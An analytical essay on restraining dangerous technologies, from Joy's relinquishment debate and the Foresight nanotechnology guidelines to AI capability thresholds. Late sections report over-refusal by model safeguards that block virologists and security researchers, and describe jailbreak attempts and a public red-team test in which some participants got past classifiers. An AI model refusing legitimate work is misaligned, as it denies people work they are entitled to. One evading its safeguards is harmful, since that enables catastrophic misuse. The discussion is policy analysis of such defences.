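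Kurzweil quotes Kaczynski's claim that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, and he agrees that benefits and risks are deeply entangled. This is in tension with his support for narrow bans, which would be as hopeless as broad ones if the entanglement were complete. His position makes sense only if people can separate dangerous designs from safe ones within a field, even though they cannot sort whole fields into good and bad. That is plausible for nanotechnology, where an engineer could distinguish a machine that copies itself in the wild from one that cannot.

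A narrow ban preserves more of the benefits, but it may be harder to check. An inspector enforcing a ban on a whole field only has to find work in that field, while one enforcing a ban on a single design has to understand what each machine does. Kurzweil did not think fine-grained relinquishment would be enough. He also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, so his alternative to Joy's inspections still involves a fair amount of monitoring.

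### The Foresight Guidelines and the broadcast architecture

Kurzweil took his main examples of fine-grained relinquishment from the Foresight Guidelines. The Foresight Institute and a sister organization developed the guidelines after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, whose participants included Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and Reynolds. The precedent for the guidelines was the US rules for research on recombinant DNA, which many privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

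The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The drafters proposed several ways to achieve this and to keep track of the machines:

- Devices would depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- Devices would store their instructions in encrypted form, so that any copying error would turn the blueprint into nonsense and the machines could not evolve.
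- Replicating systems would keep audit trails, and devices would have built-in expiry dates.
- Devices would need signals from outside in order to replicate.

The last of these is Merkle's broadcast architecture, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains in detail. A living organism carries a complete set of plans for making another one, and so did the self-replicating machines in early designs. In the broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the plans instead and sends instructions to a great many tiny constructors, which carry them out step by step without storing them. Similarly, a cell's nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins. In a description quoted in the book, the constructors are "gutless wonders" that can barely follow an order to move an arm one nanometer to the left.

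A constructor that escaped from the factory would stop working because it would have no instructions. Freitas and Merkle therefore call the design "inherently safe," especially when the central computer is an ordinary, full-sized one under human control. The constructors are also smaller, simpler and quick to switch to a new product, so honest developers might choose the design even if they did not care about safety.

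A deliberate attacker has no such reason. The Guidelines are voluntary, and an attacker who can design a machine can leave the safeguards out. Someone less skilled might try to alter or take over a machine that others had built. Some kinds of misuse don't require self-replication at all. Peterson listed three main concerns for Congress: very rapid production of conventional weapons, surveillance of whole populations with tiny sensors, and new weapons resembling "smart" chemical weapons. Whoever controlled a factory could still make these weapons and sensors, even if no constructor ever escaped from it.

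Reynolds agreed that the real problem was "not accident, but abuse." He expected built-in safety to prevent accidents but to give only partial protection against abuse, and thought determined offenders could get around licensing. He was more hopeful about professional ethics, because colleagues can notice misconduct that government inspectors would miss. Such scrutiny would help against a rogue employee in a normal laboratory, but much less against a secret state program whose members all support its goal.

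The safeguards would still make an attack harder. If no commercial machine could replicate by itself, an attacker would have no replicator to steal and would have to design one, which is difficult. This might exclude most of the lone individuals Rees worried about.

The drafters were less consistent about bans. They endorsed no treaty, and argued that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. But their own rule against free replicators has the same weakness, since one developer who ignores it could defeat it. Their best defense is that a narrow rule leaves everyone else with the knowledge and equipment to respond, which is an advantage over a broad ban if they can respond in time.

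### Kurzweil's testimony to Congress

Kurzweil acknowledged these limits at the same hearing as Peterson. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he expected the Guidelines to work against accidental release but called intentional release "more complex and more challenging." He said a sufficiently determined opponent could defeat each layer of protection, including the broadcast architecture. He concluded that any protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so defenders have to keep improving their protections, as they had done fairly successfully against computer viruses.

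Most of his practical advice was about biology, which he considered the more immediate danger. He said the broadcast architecture is impossible there because organisms carry their own instructions. He also pointed out that scientists developing treatments, unlike terrorists, need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, and that they cannot ethically test defenses against biological weapons on people. He wanted faster approval, more tolerance of risk in medical research, and much more investment in drugs that work against many viruses. For nanotechnology, he thought it was too early to build specific defenses because nobody yet knew what they would have to stop.

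The hearing had a modest effect on legislation. According to Freitas and Merkle, the bill the House passed called for a study of safety standards covering self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. Peterson had asked for a feasibility review of molecular manufacturing instead, and Freitas and Merkle regretted the law's narrower wording.

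### Manufacturing without free replicators

Kurzweil told Congress that nanotechnology would need self-replication because useful work would take billions or trillions of devices, and copying was the cheapest way to make that many. Chris Phoenix and Drexler disputed this a year later in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of their proposal, developers would make nanoscale tools and put them together in factories. In one such design, by Merkle, machines join tiny parts into progressively larger ones until the product reaches ordinary size. Production can still grow quickly because people can use tools to make more and better tools, as blacksmiths did, but no single machine can copy itself. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as "a light bulb pulled from its socket."

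Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be simpler, safer and more efficient than using replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition. If he and Phoenix were right, a ban on free replicators would sacrifice almost no benefits, which makes it about the best possible case for fine-grained relinquishment. Foresight revised its Guidelines in October 2004 to say that molecular manufacturing systems should use no self-replicating machines. It also added scorecards on which developers could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5.

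Deliberate misuse remained a problem. The revised Guidelines acknowledge that self-replicating machines are still theoretically possible and that someone might build them anyway. The Guidelines also list military applications, including cheap precision munitions, which a factory could make without replicators.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Kurzweil had to decide how fine-grained relinquishment applied to biology. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in the 1918 pandemic, and its full genome was available in GenBank, a public database. Within days, Kurzweil called for the genome to be removed (KurzweilAI, *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'*, 2005). He and Joy then argued for its removal together in *A recipe for destruction* (2005).

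Kurzweil and Joy called the publication "extremely foolish" and considered the genome more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb. This was partly for the reason Joy had given in 2000, that an attacker needs no rare materials, and partly because a contagious virus could kill tens of millions of people, compared with up to a million for a bomb in a large city. The journal *Science* had required the scientists to make the genome public as a condition of publishing their paper. Supporters said the work would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy answered that researchers could publish specific findings, such as a mutation that might explain the virus's severity, and share the full sequence only with scientists who provided security assurances. They admitted it was probably too late to do this for this genome.

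Their agreement suggests the two men were closer than the debate of 2000 implied. Joy did not ask virologists to stop studying influenza, and Kurzweil accepted that scientists should keep some knowledge from the public. This was a significant concession for Kurzweil, who had told Congress in 2003 that restricting knowledge about computer viruses would have slowed the response to them and favored attackers. The most natural way to reconcile his positions is that programmers can often fix software quickly, and few people die in the meantime, whereas a pandemic can kill millions before a vaccine is ready. If so, the case for openness depends on how fast defenders can respond, a condition missing from Drexler's letter.

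Kurzweil and Joy's agreement is weaker evidence that publication was a mistake. Neither man was a virologist, and they did not estimate how much open access to the genome would help pandemic research or how likely anyone was to misuse it. They also chose an unusually clear case, a virus that had already killed tens of millions of people. For less notorious viruses, scientists would have to decide which sequences to withhold and whom to trust with them. Kurzweil and Joy left those decisions to international agreements that did not yet exist.

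## The case for leaving innovation free until harm is shown

Kurzweil would forbid a few dangerous designs before anyone had misused them. Other critics of Joy thought that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should first have to prove that the restriction is needed. A month after Joy's essay, the Extropy Institute published a reply by Max More, a philosopher there, titled *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted using technology to overcome human limits.

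More called relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling." He argued that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that could bring them medicine, wealth and military power. Nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought that if only responsible developers held back, this would amount to unilateral disarmament, a view Peterson later shared.

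More's moral objection was to the harm that relinquishment would do. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and could bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment looks like a similarly good bet only if it requires little sacrifice and is likely to work. More thought that it had practically no chance of working, and that everyone the abandoned technologies could have cured would die. He called ordinary aging and death a "serial extinction" that people ignore because they are used to it.

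This is a fair criticism of Joy, who acknowledged the benefits but did not try to estimate how many lives would be lost by giving them up. More also wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate. Few governments could adopt that view, and the case for free innovation doesn't depend on it.

### The proactionary principle

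*The Proactionary Principle*, which More wrote after a 2004 summit, turned his complaint into a rule for policymakers. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which he accused of assuming the worst about new technology while assuming that restrictions do no harm. He argued that the precautionary principle, if widely applied in the past, would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. The legal scholar Sunstein had already argued, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), that the strongest versions of that principle forbid every option, since inaction is risky too.

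More's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction and requires decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and should restrict an activity only if its potential impact has "both significant probability and severity." Even then, they should discount the harm if people could adapt to it. A revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds that they should arrange in advance to revisit each decision.

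Who bears the burden of proof matters more when the evidence is thin, as it almost always is for catastrophic misuse, because there have been so few cases. Whoever bears the burden will usually lose, so the choice between the two principles is very important here. But More's arguments for his own principle are mostly about products with possible side effects, such as pesticides and genetically modified crops, rather than deliberate misuse. He praises the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. Such liability may well restrain a chemical company, but it won't deter someone who plans to die in the attack.

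The requirement of significant probability is also a problem. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a billion people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths a year. An official could reasonably call that probability insignificant and do nothing, although the expected harm is greater than that of many proven hazards. More says elsewhere in the principle that irreversible impacts should take priority over transient ones, but he doesn't explain what to do when the irreversible impact is also the hypothetical one.

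### Forecasts that leave society out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had made a forecasting mistake. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) wrote that Joy saw the technology hurtling toward society but saw nothing that could slow it. They attributed this to "tunnel vision," in which futurists follow the technology and leave out courts, markets, governments and protesters. They said futurists also tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million," as though the first step made all the others trivial.

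Nuclear power was the main example in Brown and Duguid's *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power a car. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100. Genetically modified food had seemed just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, but then consumers boycotted it, farmers uprooted crops, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

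Brown and Duguid also argued that a warning can prevent the future it describes. Malthus predicted that population growth would starve society, and H. G. Wells predicted that technology would crush it. Brown and Duguid thought both men helped to prove themselves wrong by alarming people into action, and they grouped Joy with Malthus and Wells.

Brown and Duguid's argument that society can shape technology is a good reason to distrust any forecast that ignores society's response, but it does little to support leaving innovation free. Regulation and treaties against proliferation helped restrain nuclear power, and many people imposed these limits before any disaster had happened nearby. Brown and Duguid cited resistance to genetic engineering as evidence for their view, while More considered that resistance harmful. If Brown and Duguid are right, calls for restraint are part of how societies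 adapt.

The nuclear example may also be too easy a case. Protesters can find a power station, and a regulator can refuse to license it, but neither can do much about a small group working in secret. Brown and Duguid doubted other people's forecasts, but they were not good forecasters themselves. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills or common sense of a five-year-old. Language models now converse fluently and write working software.

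### Dyson and the liberty of unlicensed experiments

Freeman Dyson, whom Joy had quoted on the Manhattan Project, debated him at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. Dyson took an extreme libertarian position at the organizers' request, and published his side in The New York Review of Books in February 2003. He accepted that biological knowledge would bring grave dangers but opposed censorship of scientific inquiry by national or international authorities.

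Dyson's model was *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 argument against requiring a license to print a book. Milton agreed that books could do great harm and was willing to punish the harmful ones, but only "thereafter," once they had done damage. Dyson suggested replacing the word "book" with "experiment." He anticipated the objection that an organism, unlike a book, cannot be recalled once released. He answered that Parliament had good reason to think books lethal, since England had just been through a civil war and religious wars were still devastating Germany.

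The analogy is weaker than Dyson allows. A book does harm by persuading readers, who can reject its claims and publish replies, whereas a virus infects people without their consent and can't be stopped by argument.

In Dyson's own best example, the Asilomar moratorium on gene-splicing, biologists acted before anyone was hurt. The moratorium lasted ten months, and the resulting guidelines forbade the most dangerous experiments outright. Dyson praised the moratorium and credited the guidelines with preventing any serious health hazard in the next 25 years. So he did accept restraint in advance, provided that scientists imposed it on themselves. His position is about who should decide, and it works only as long as the people who want to do harm are outside the profession or afraid of their colleagues.

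### Reynolds's three futures for nanotechnology

Glenn Reynolds compared three policies for molecular nanotechnology in 2003: prohibition, military control, and modest regulation with plenty of civilian research.

A prohibition would have to define what it covers. Reynolds argued that if it covered only the final devices, researchers could lawfully do nearly all the work leading up to them and finish it in secret, but if it covered everything relevant, it would obstruct chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would also have little to look for, because the main tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. He thought, as the Foresight Guidelines also argued, that even a nearly perfect ban would leave the technology to whoever evaded it.

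That last argument depends on who the attacker is. If the danger is a determined state, stopping everyone else achieves little. But suppose 100,000 groups could each build the weapon and each had a small chance of using it. A ban that stopped 99.999 percent of them would leave one. An imperfect ban could remove nearly all of the risk from the lone individuals whom Rees and Joy feared.

Military control would give at least one government the means to respond. Reynolds used American nuclear secrecy to illustrate the absurdities of such control. In 1953 a scientist who had left the atomic program did weapons calculations in his own laboratory and asked officials for a safe to keep them in. The request caused turmoil because he had no clearance and so could not lawfully possess his own calculations. Reynolds also thought that secret technology would be less reliable, since fewer people would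 find its faults, and that officials might control access to cures for cancer and old age.

Reynolds therefore preferred something like the US rules for recombinant DNA research, the precedent for the Foresight Guidelines. Officials relaxed those rules as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated. He warned that strict rules can backfire. Demanding standards for workplace toxins had so overburdened the responsible agency that it regulated only ten of them, and expensive requirements for new cars encourage people to keep driving older, dirtier ones.

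Modest regulation was the best of his three options for a technology that barely existed. But his evidence for it is a record of avoiding accidents, and he said the real problem was abuse. He also noted that scientists could by then synthesize viruses in ordinary laboratories, and thought this danger was perhaps more immediate than nanotechnology. He took comfort in the fact that many countries had possessed biological weapons for decades without significant military use. That record is some evidence of how governments, which fear retaliation, will behave, but much weaker evidence of how terrorists will.

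### Encryption in autumn 2001

Limiting encryption is the best example of a restraint that was proposed in an emergency and rightly rejected. On September 13, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg told the Senate that technology companies had an obligation to help the government get the keys to encrypted messages, under court oversight. In the speech, reproduced in FITUG's *H.R. 2500* (2001), he recalled asking Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, what the bureau's most significant problem was, and Freeh more or less answering that it was encryption. Six days later Gregg called for a "new regime," according to the Congressional Record's *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today* (2001). He wanted to make foreign companies comply by threatening their access to the American market.

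EPIC's *Cryptography Policy* records privacy advocates' objections that such access would be costly, open to massive abuse and ineffective against crime. The security objection, which Schneier repeated in *Efforts to Limit Encryption Are Bad for Security* (2001), was at least as serious. If someone stores spare keys for the government, a thief who steals them can read everybody's messages.

The proposal lasted about a month. On October 16 a spokesman said Gregg had "no intention" of introducing a bill, McCullagh (2001) reported in *Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*. The industry association CCIA (2001) welcomed the decision and noted that it had sent a letter opposing the plan. It is unclear how much the letter mattered. The same spokesman had said on September 18 that Gregg had no plans for legislation at that point, so the proposal may never have been very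 firm.

Ten years before the September 2001 attacks, Phil Zimmermann developed PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. On September 21 the *Washington Post* reported that he was "overwhelmed with feelings of guilt." In *No Regrets About Developing PGP*, Zimmermann (2001) replied that he had wept over the attacks, but not out of guilt. He felt bad that terrorists might use PGP and had reexamined his principles, but he still concluded that strong cryptography "does more good for a democratic society than harm," even if terrorists can use it.

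The White House, the FBI, Congress, industry and academics had argued about encryption throughout the 1990s, with terrorism as a central issue, and the country had decided against government access. Zimmermann also thought it would be a terrible mistake to reverse that decision under emotional pressure. In October he told The Register (2001) that governments were not using the intelligence they already had. He thought conventional policing and the ability to translate Arabic documents would help more.

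Later events mostly supported Zimmermann. Encryption came to protect online banking, shopping, medical records and the private messages of billions of people. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read. Criminals also use encryption, as he had accepted they would.

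### Why encryption may be a special case

Publishing an encryption method can make it safer, because outsiders find flaws that the developers then fix. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how this became the accepted view in computer security. Researchers still usually report a flaw privately and publish it only after a delay, so that the developer has time to repair it. This practice depends on a quick repair, which is often possible for software but not for people exposed to a new virus.

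Unlike a design for a contagious pathogen, encryption also doesn't supply a weapon, and the police can still use informants, searches and plotters' own mistakes to catch those who encrypt their messages. By 2001 Congress could also draw on ten years of public use of PGP, whereas a government that has to decide about a new and possibly lethal technology before its release has no comparable experience.

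The episode shows that officials can overestimate a danger just after an attack, and underestimate what a restriction would destroy. But it involves only one technology, which turned out well, so it gives little information about how often similar decisions would turn out badly.

### The argument about AI

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, revived More's moral argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder, and he named the precautionary principle as an enemy. A full count of lives has to include both the people whom a delayed treatment would have saved and the people whom a misused system might kill.

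Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to change how they work. They prefer policies that help society withstand and recover from harm (resilience) to policies that limit who can have powerful models (nonproliferation). They argue that such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave society fragile if they fail. They also point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defenses elsewhere, such as in email filters.

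This works well for fraud, where each failure costs relatively little and the filters improve with experience. Slow adoption is less reassuring about catastrophic misuse, because a hospital has to buy a system, test it and retrain its staff, while an attacker needs only one success and no one's approval. For an engineered virus, the counterparts to email filters would be checks on synthetic DNA orders, early detection and vaccines, so resilience is enough only if those work well enough.

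The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed largely to remove obstacles to AI, and it encouraged open-weight models. But it also recommended that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Even an administration keen to deregulate made an exception for the danger of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe before one had happened.

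Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, divided the field similarly in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, published in January 2026 (Frazier, 2026). He wants "permissionless innovation" for what he calls boring AI, meaning everything short of systems smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields. His example of bad regulation is a set of state proposals to make companion chatbots notify users, as often as every hour, that they are using AI, even though nobody knows whether the notices work. He would add expiry dates and data collection requirements to such laws. At the frontier he would allow intervention, but only against "proven, empirical risks," so whether governments could act to prevent catastrophic misuse would depend almost entirely on what counts as proof.

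### When the first harm is too large

Gregg stated the main objection to waiting for proof in his speech of September 19. Police normally act after someone has broken the law, he said, but terrorism can do such extreme harm that they have to act beforehand. He was wrong about encryption, but the general point is sound. Waiting for evidence is a good policy when the first harms are small and people can correct the mistake. Regulators can withdraw a food additive that makes 50 people ill, but if the first proof that a technology is dangerous is a pandemic that kills 50 million people, even a well-designed rule will come too late to prevent those deaths.

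Defenders of free innovation can reply that disasters usually come after smaller warnings. The anthrax letters led to a great deal of work on biodefense. This is often true, but it depends on the early attackers being incompetent or using weapons that don't spread, since an attack with an effective contagious agent may not stay small.

They can also reply that researchers can find evidence of danger before anyone releases a technology. Tests can show, for example, whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, or whether a machine can replicate outside the laboratory. More's principle allows for this, since it calls for structured forecasts based on the available science. I find this the better reply because it still demands evidence but doesn't require anyone to be harmed first.

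Requiring tests does change the position, however, because someone must have the authority to require them and the developer has to wait for the results. In effect, the developer bears part of the burden of proof. More, Reynolds and Frazier could accept this for a few technologies and still insist that any restriction be narrow, proportionate to the danger and open to revision. But they could no longer say that innovators should be free to proceed until someone has been hurt.

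## The case for putting defenses first and limiting access

If developers find through testing that a technology is dangerous, they can hold it back until people have some protection against it, or let only some people use it, rather than abandon it or release it to everyone. Frontier AI companies now mostly take this position, at least in their published policies. It began as an argument about the order in which people should invent things.

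### Which technology comes first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down technologies that increase the risk of human extinction and speeding up those that reduce it. For molecular nanotechnology, one of his examples, he wanted defenses in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. Drexler had argued mostly about who should develop the technology first, but Bostrom also cared about the order in which technologies were developed.

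The proposal assumes that people can change when a technology arrives even if they can't stop it forever. Suppose researchers would otherwise develop a new weapon in 2040 and a good defense against it in 2045, leaving the world exposed for five years. If governments delayed the weapon by three years and sped up the defense by three, the defense would arrive a year before the weapon.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk, and each has a counterpart in the argument about nanotechnology. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology, as Merkle's broadcast architecture would have done. Defensive technologies are separate technologies that limit the damage, like the broad antiviral drugs Kurzweil wanted. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, like the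 factories without free replicators that Phoenix and Drexler proposed.

One precedent cited for putting defenses first is clean energy, which governments advanced to reduce the harm from fossil fuels. This is good evidence that governments can change when a technology is developed. It is weaker evidence that they can choose the right technologies to favor, because scientists had already measured much of the harm from coal and oil, whereas the harm from catastrophic misuse has to be predicted.

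Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar position from a more libertarian starting point. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), his response to Andreessen's manifesto, he called for "d/acc," or defensive acceleration. Buterin agrees that delaying technology usually does harm, but wants people to favor technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software. He especially likes defenses that work without anyone deciding who can be trusted, such as clean air, which protects everybody in a building. He is much less keen on limiting access, because somebody has to draw up a list of approved users and he distrusts that kind of power. In January 2025 he also proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

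### The urn of inventions

Bostrom doubted that such defenses would always be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one mostly by luck, since they can't see a ball's color before drawing it. They also can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

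He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. When physicists discovered fission, they did not know that a bomb would require materials that are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made one from household materials, cities might not have survived for long. Most people would never have used such a bomb, but among billions of people, enough would have.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as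 the death of 15 percent of the world's population (more than a billion people) or the loss of half of world output for over a decade.

He lists four possible responses:

- Restrict technological development. Bostrom considers a general halt unrealistic, but thinks that slowing particular technologies could help.
- Change people's motives, so that very few want to cause such destruction.
- Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
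- Establish effective global governance.

Changing people's motives helps little unless it works on almost everyone. If 10,000 people were willing and able to destroy a city, dissuading 99 percent of them would still leave 100. Bostrom therefore puts more weight on policing and global governance, although he recognizes that policing good enough to stop every attacker would require intrusive surveillance.

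The hypothesis is hard to test. The absence of a black ball so far suggests that they are not common, but it is weak evidence about new fields. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

How dangerous a technology is also depends on a society's defenses, so a ball's color is less fixed than the urn metaphor suggests. A contagious virus that would ruin a society that needs a year to produce a vaccine might be manageable for one that needs a month. The more a society can do in advance to limit the harm from such threats, the less it needs the kind of policing Bostrom describes.

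### Staged release and capability thresholds

OpenAI tried limiting access in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. In February it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

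GPT-2 looks harmless today, and some researchers said at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating its danger. Delaying the full model's release did little harm, but it also achieved little, because two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy in August. OpenAI also had not specified in advance what finding would make it stop.

Capability thresholds are meant to fill that gap. A developer names a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model has it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold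 until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, since it can do damage before its release if someone steals it or it acts without authorization. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that these policies share commitments to halt development if safeguards aren't ready.

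In 2025 several companies acted on their thresholds by adding safeguards to new models after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts). These companies put the burden of proof on themselves, since nobody had shown that the models would provide such help.

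In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and initially reserved the most advanced security functions for a small group of testers.

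Raman and colleagues point out that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well everyone else can defend themselves. But estimates of the risk of rare catastrophes span such a wide range that developers may not be able to set a clear threshold from them, whereas they can at least test what a model does. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for the uncertainty.

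### How well the safeguards work

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organization GovAI, identifies five current practices: testing the model before release, filtering its training data, training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and controlling who has access.

Filtering removes dangerous material from an AI model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained fairly small models on data without text that could help with biological weapons. The models learned little about the subject even when the researchers trained them further on a large amount of such text, and filtering did not noticeably weaken their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models because users can remove their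 other safeguards.

But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering is expensive and error-prone, and that developers have to wait a long time to find out whether it worked. Bengio and colleagues report that it also seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. Removing only the dangerous part of biology may therefore be difficult, and a model that never learned virology can't help virologists with legitimate work.

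In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent failure rate would still be too high if refusals were the only protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

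Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and can block what the model itself would have allowed. If classifiers caught nine in ten of the attempts that got past the model, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would drop to about 8 percent. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but real ones aren't, and a trick that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. But a developer can ban someone after the first few failures, and building a weapon would probably take many correct answers.

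Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measured the effect of such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In an automated test, attempts to get dangerous information succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent with them. Anthropic then invited the public to try, and within about a week four of 339 participants had obtained answers to all eight forbidden questions. Bengio and colleagues also find that, across the industry, attacks succeed less often than they used to but still fairly often. They think there are fundamental limits to how well open-weight models can be safeguarded.

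The safeguards also stop some legitimate work. In Anthropic's test, the filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, though they used about 24 percent more computing power. That average may hide most of the disruption, because the people whose requests look dangerous are disproportionately virologists and security researchers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a question about weaknesses in a country's response to biological threats could come from an official fixing them or from someone planning an attack.

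OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive cybersecurity and work that does not appear directly related to security. It expected the checks to interfere more at launch than it ultimately wanted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, said that Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding refusals of harmless requests. Neither announcement includes an estimate of how much useful research the safeguards prevent, so it is hard to judge whether they are justified.

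Vetted access is supposed to reduce this problem by letting trusted researchers do what the general public can't. It works best for people with a recognized employer who can vouch for them. An independent researcher, or a laboratory in a country where the company has few contacts, may find it harder to qualify.

### Amodei on who sets the size of the risk

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent recent case for this position in two essays. In January 2026, he argued that AI could give destructive abilities to people who already had the motive to use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) rejects the question of whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, because he thinks it treats building AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the size of the risk depends on what developers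 and governments do. For example, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the model's safeguards and how carefully the developer tested them. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small."

Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, which people debating AI often forget. But safeguards still leave some risk, and somebody has to decide whether the benefits justify it. The main dispute is over how small that remaining risk can be. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts his answer more than he argues for it.

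No single developer controls the whole risk. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe. The combined chance is about 23 percent. If four of them reduce their own chance to 0.1 percent, the total falls to about 5.4 percent. That is a large reduction, but the four companies can't bring the total below 5 percent unless the fifth also reduces its risk.

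Amodei's answer is a "race to the top." Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some recruits choose Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He acknowledges that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

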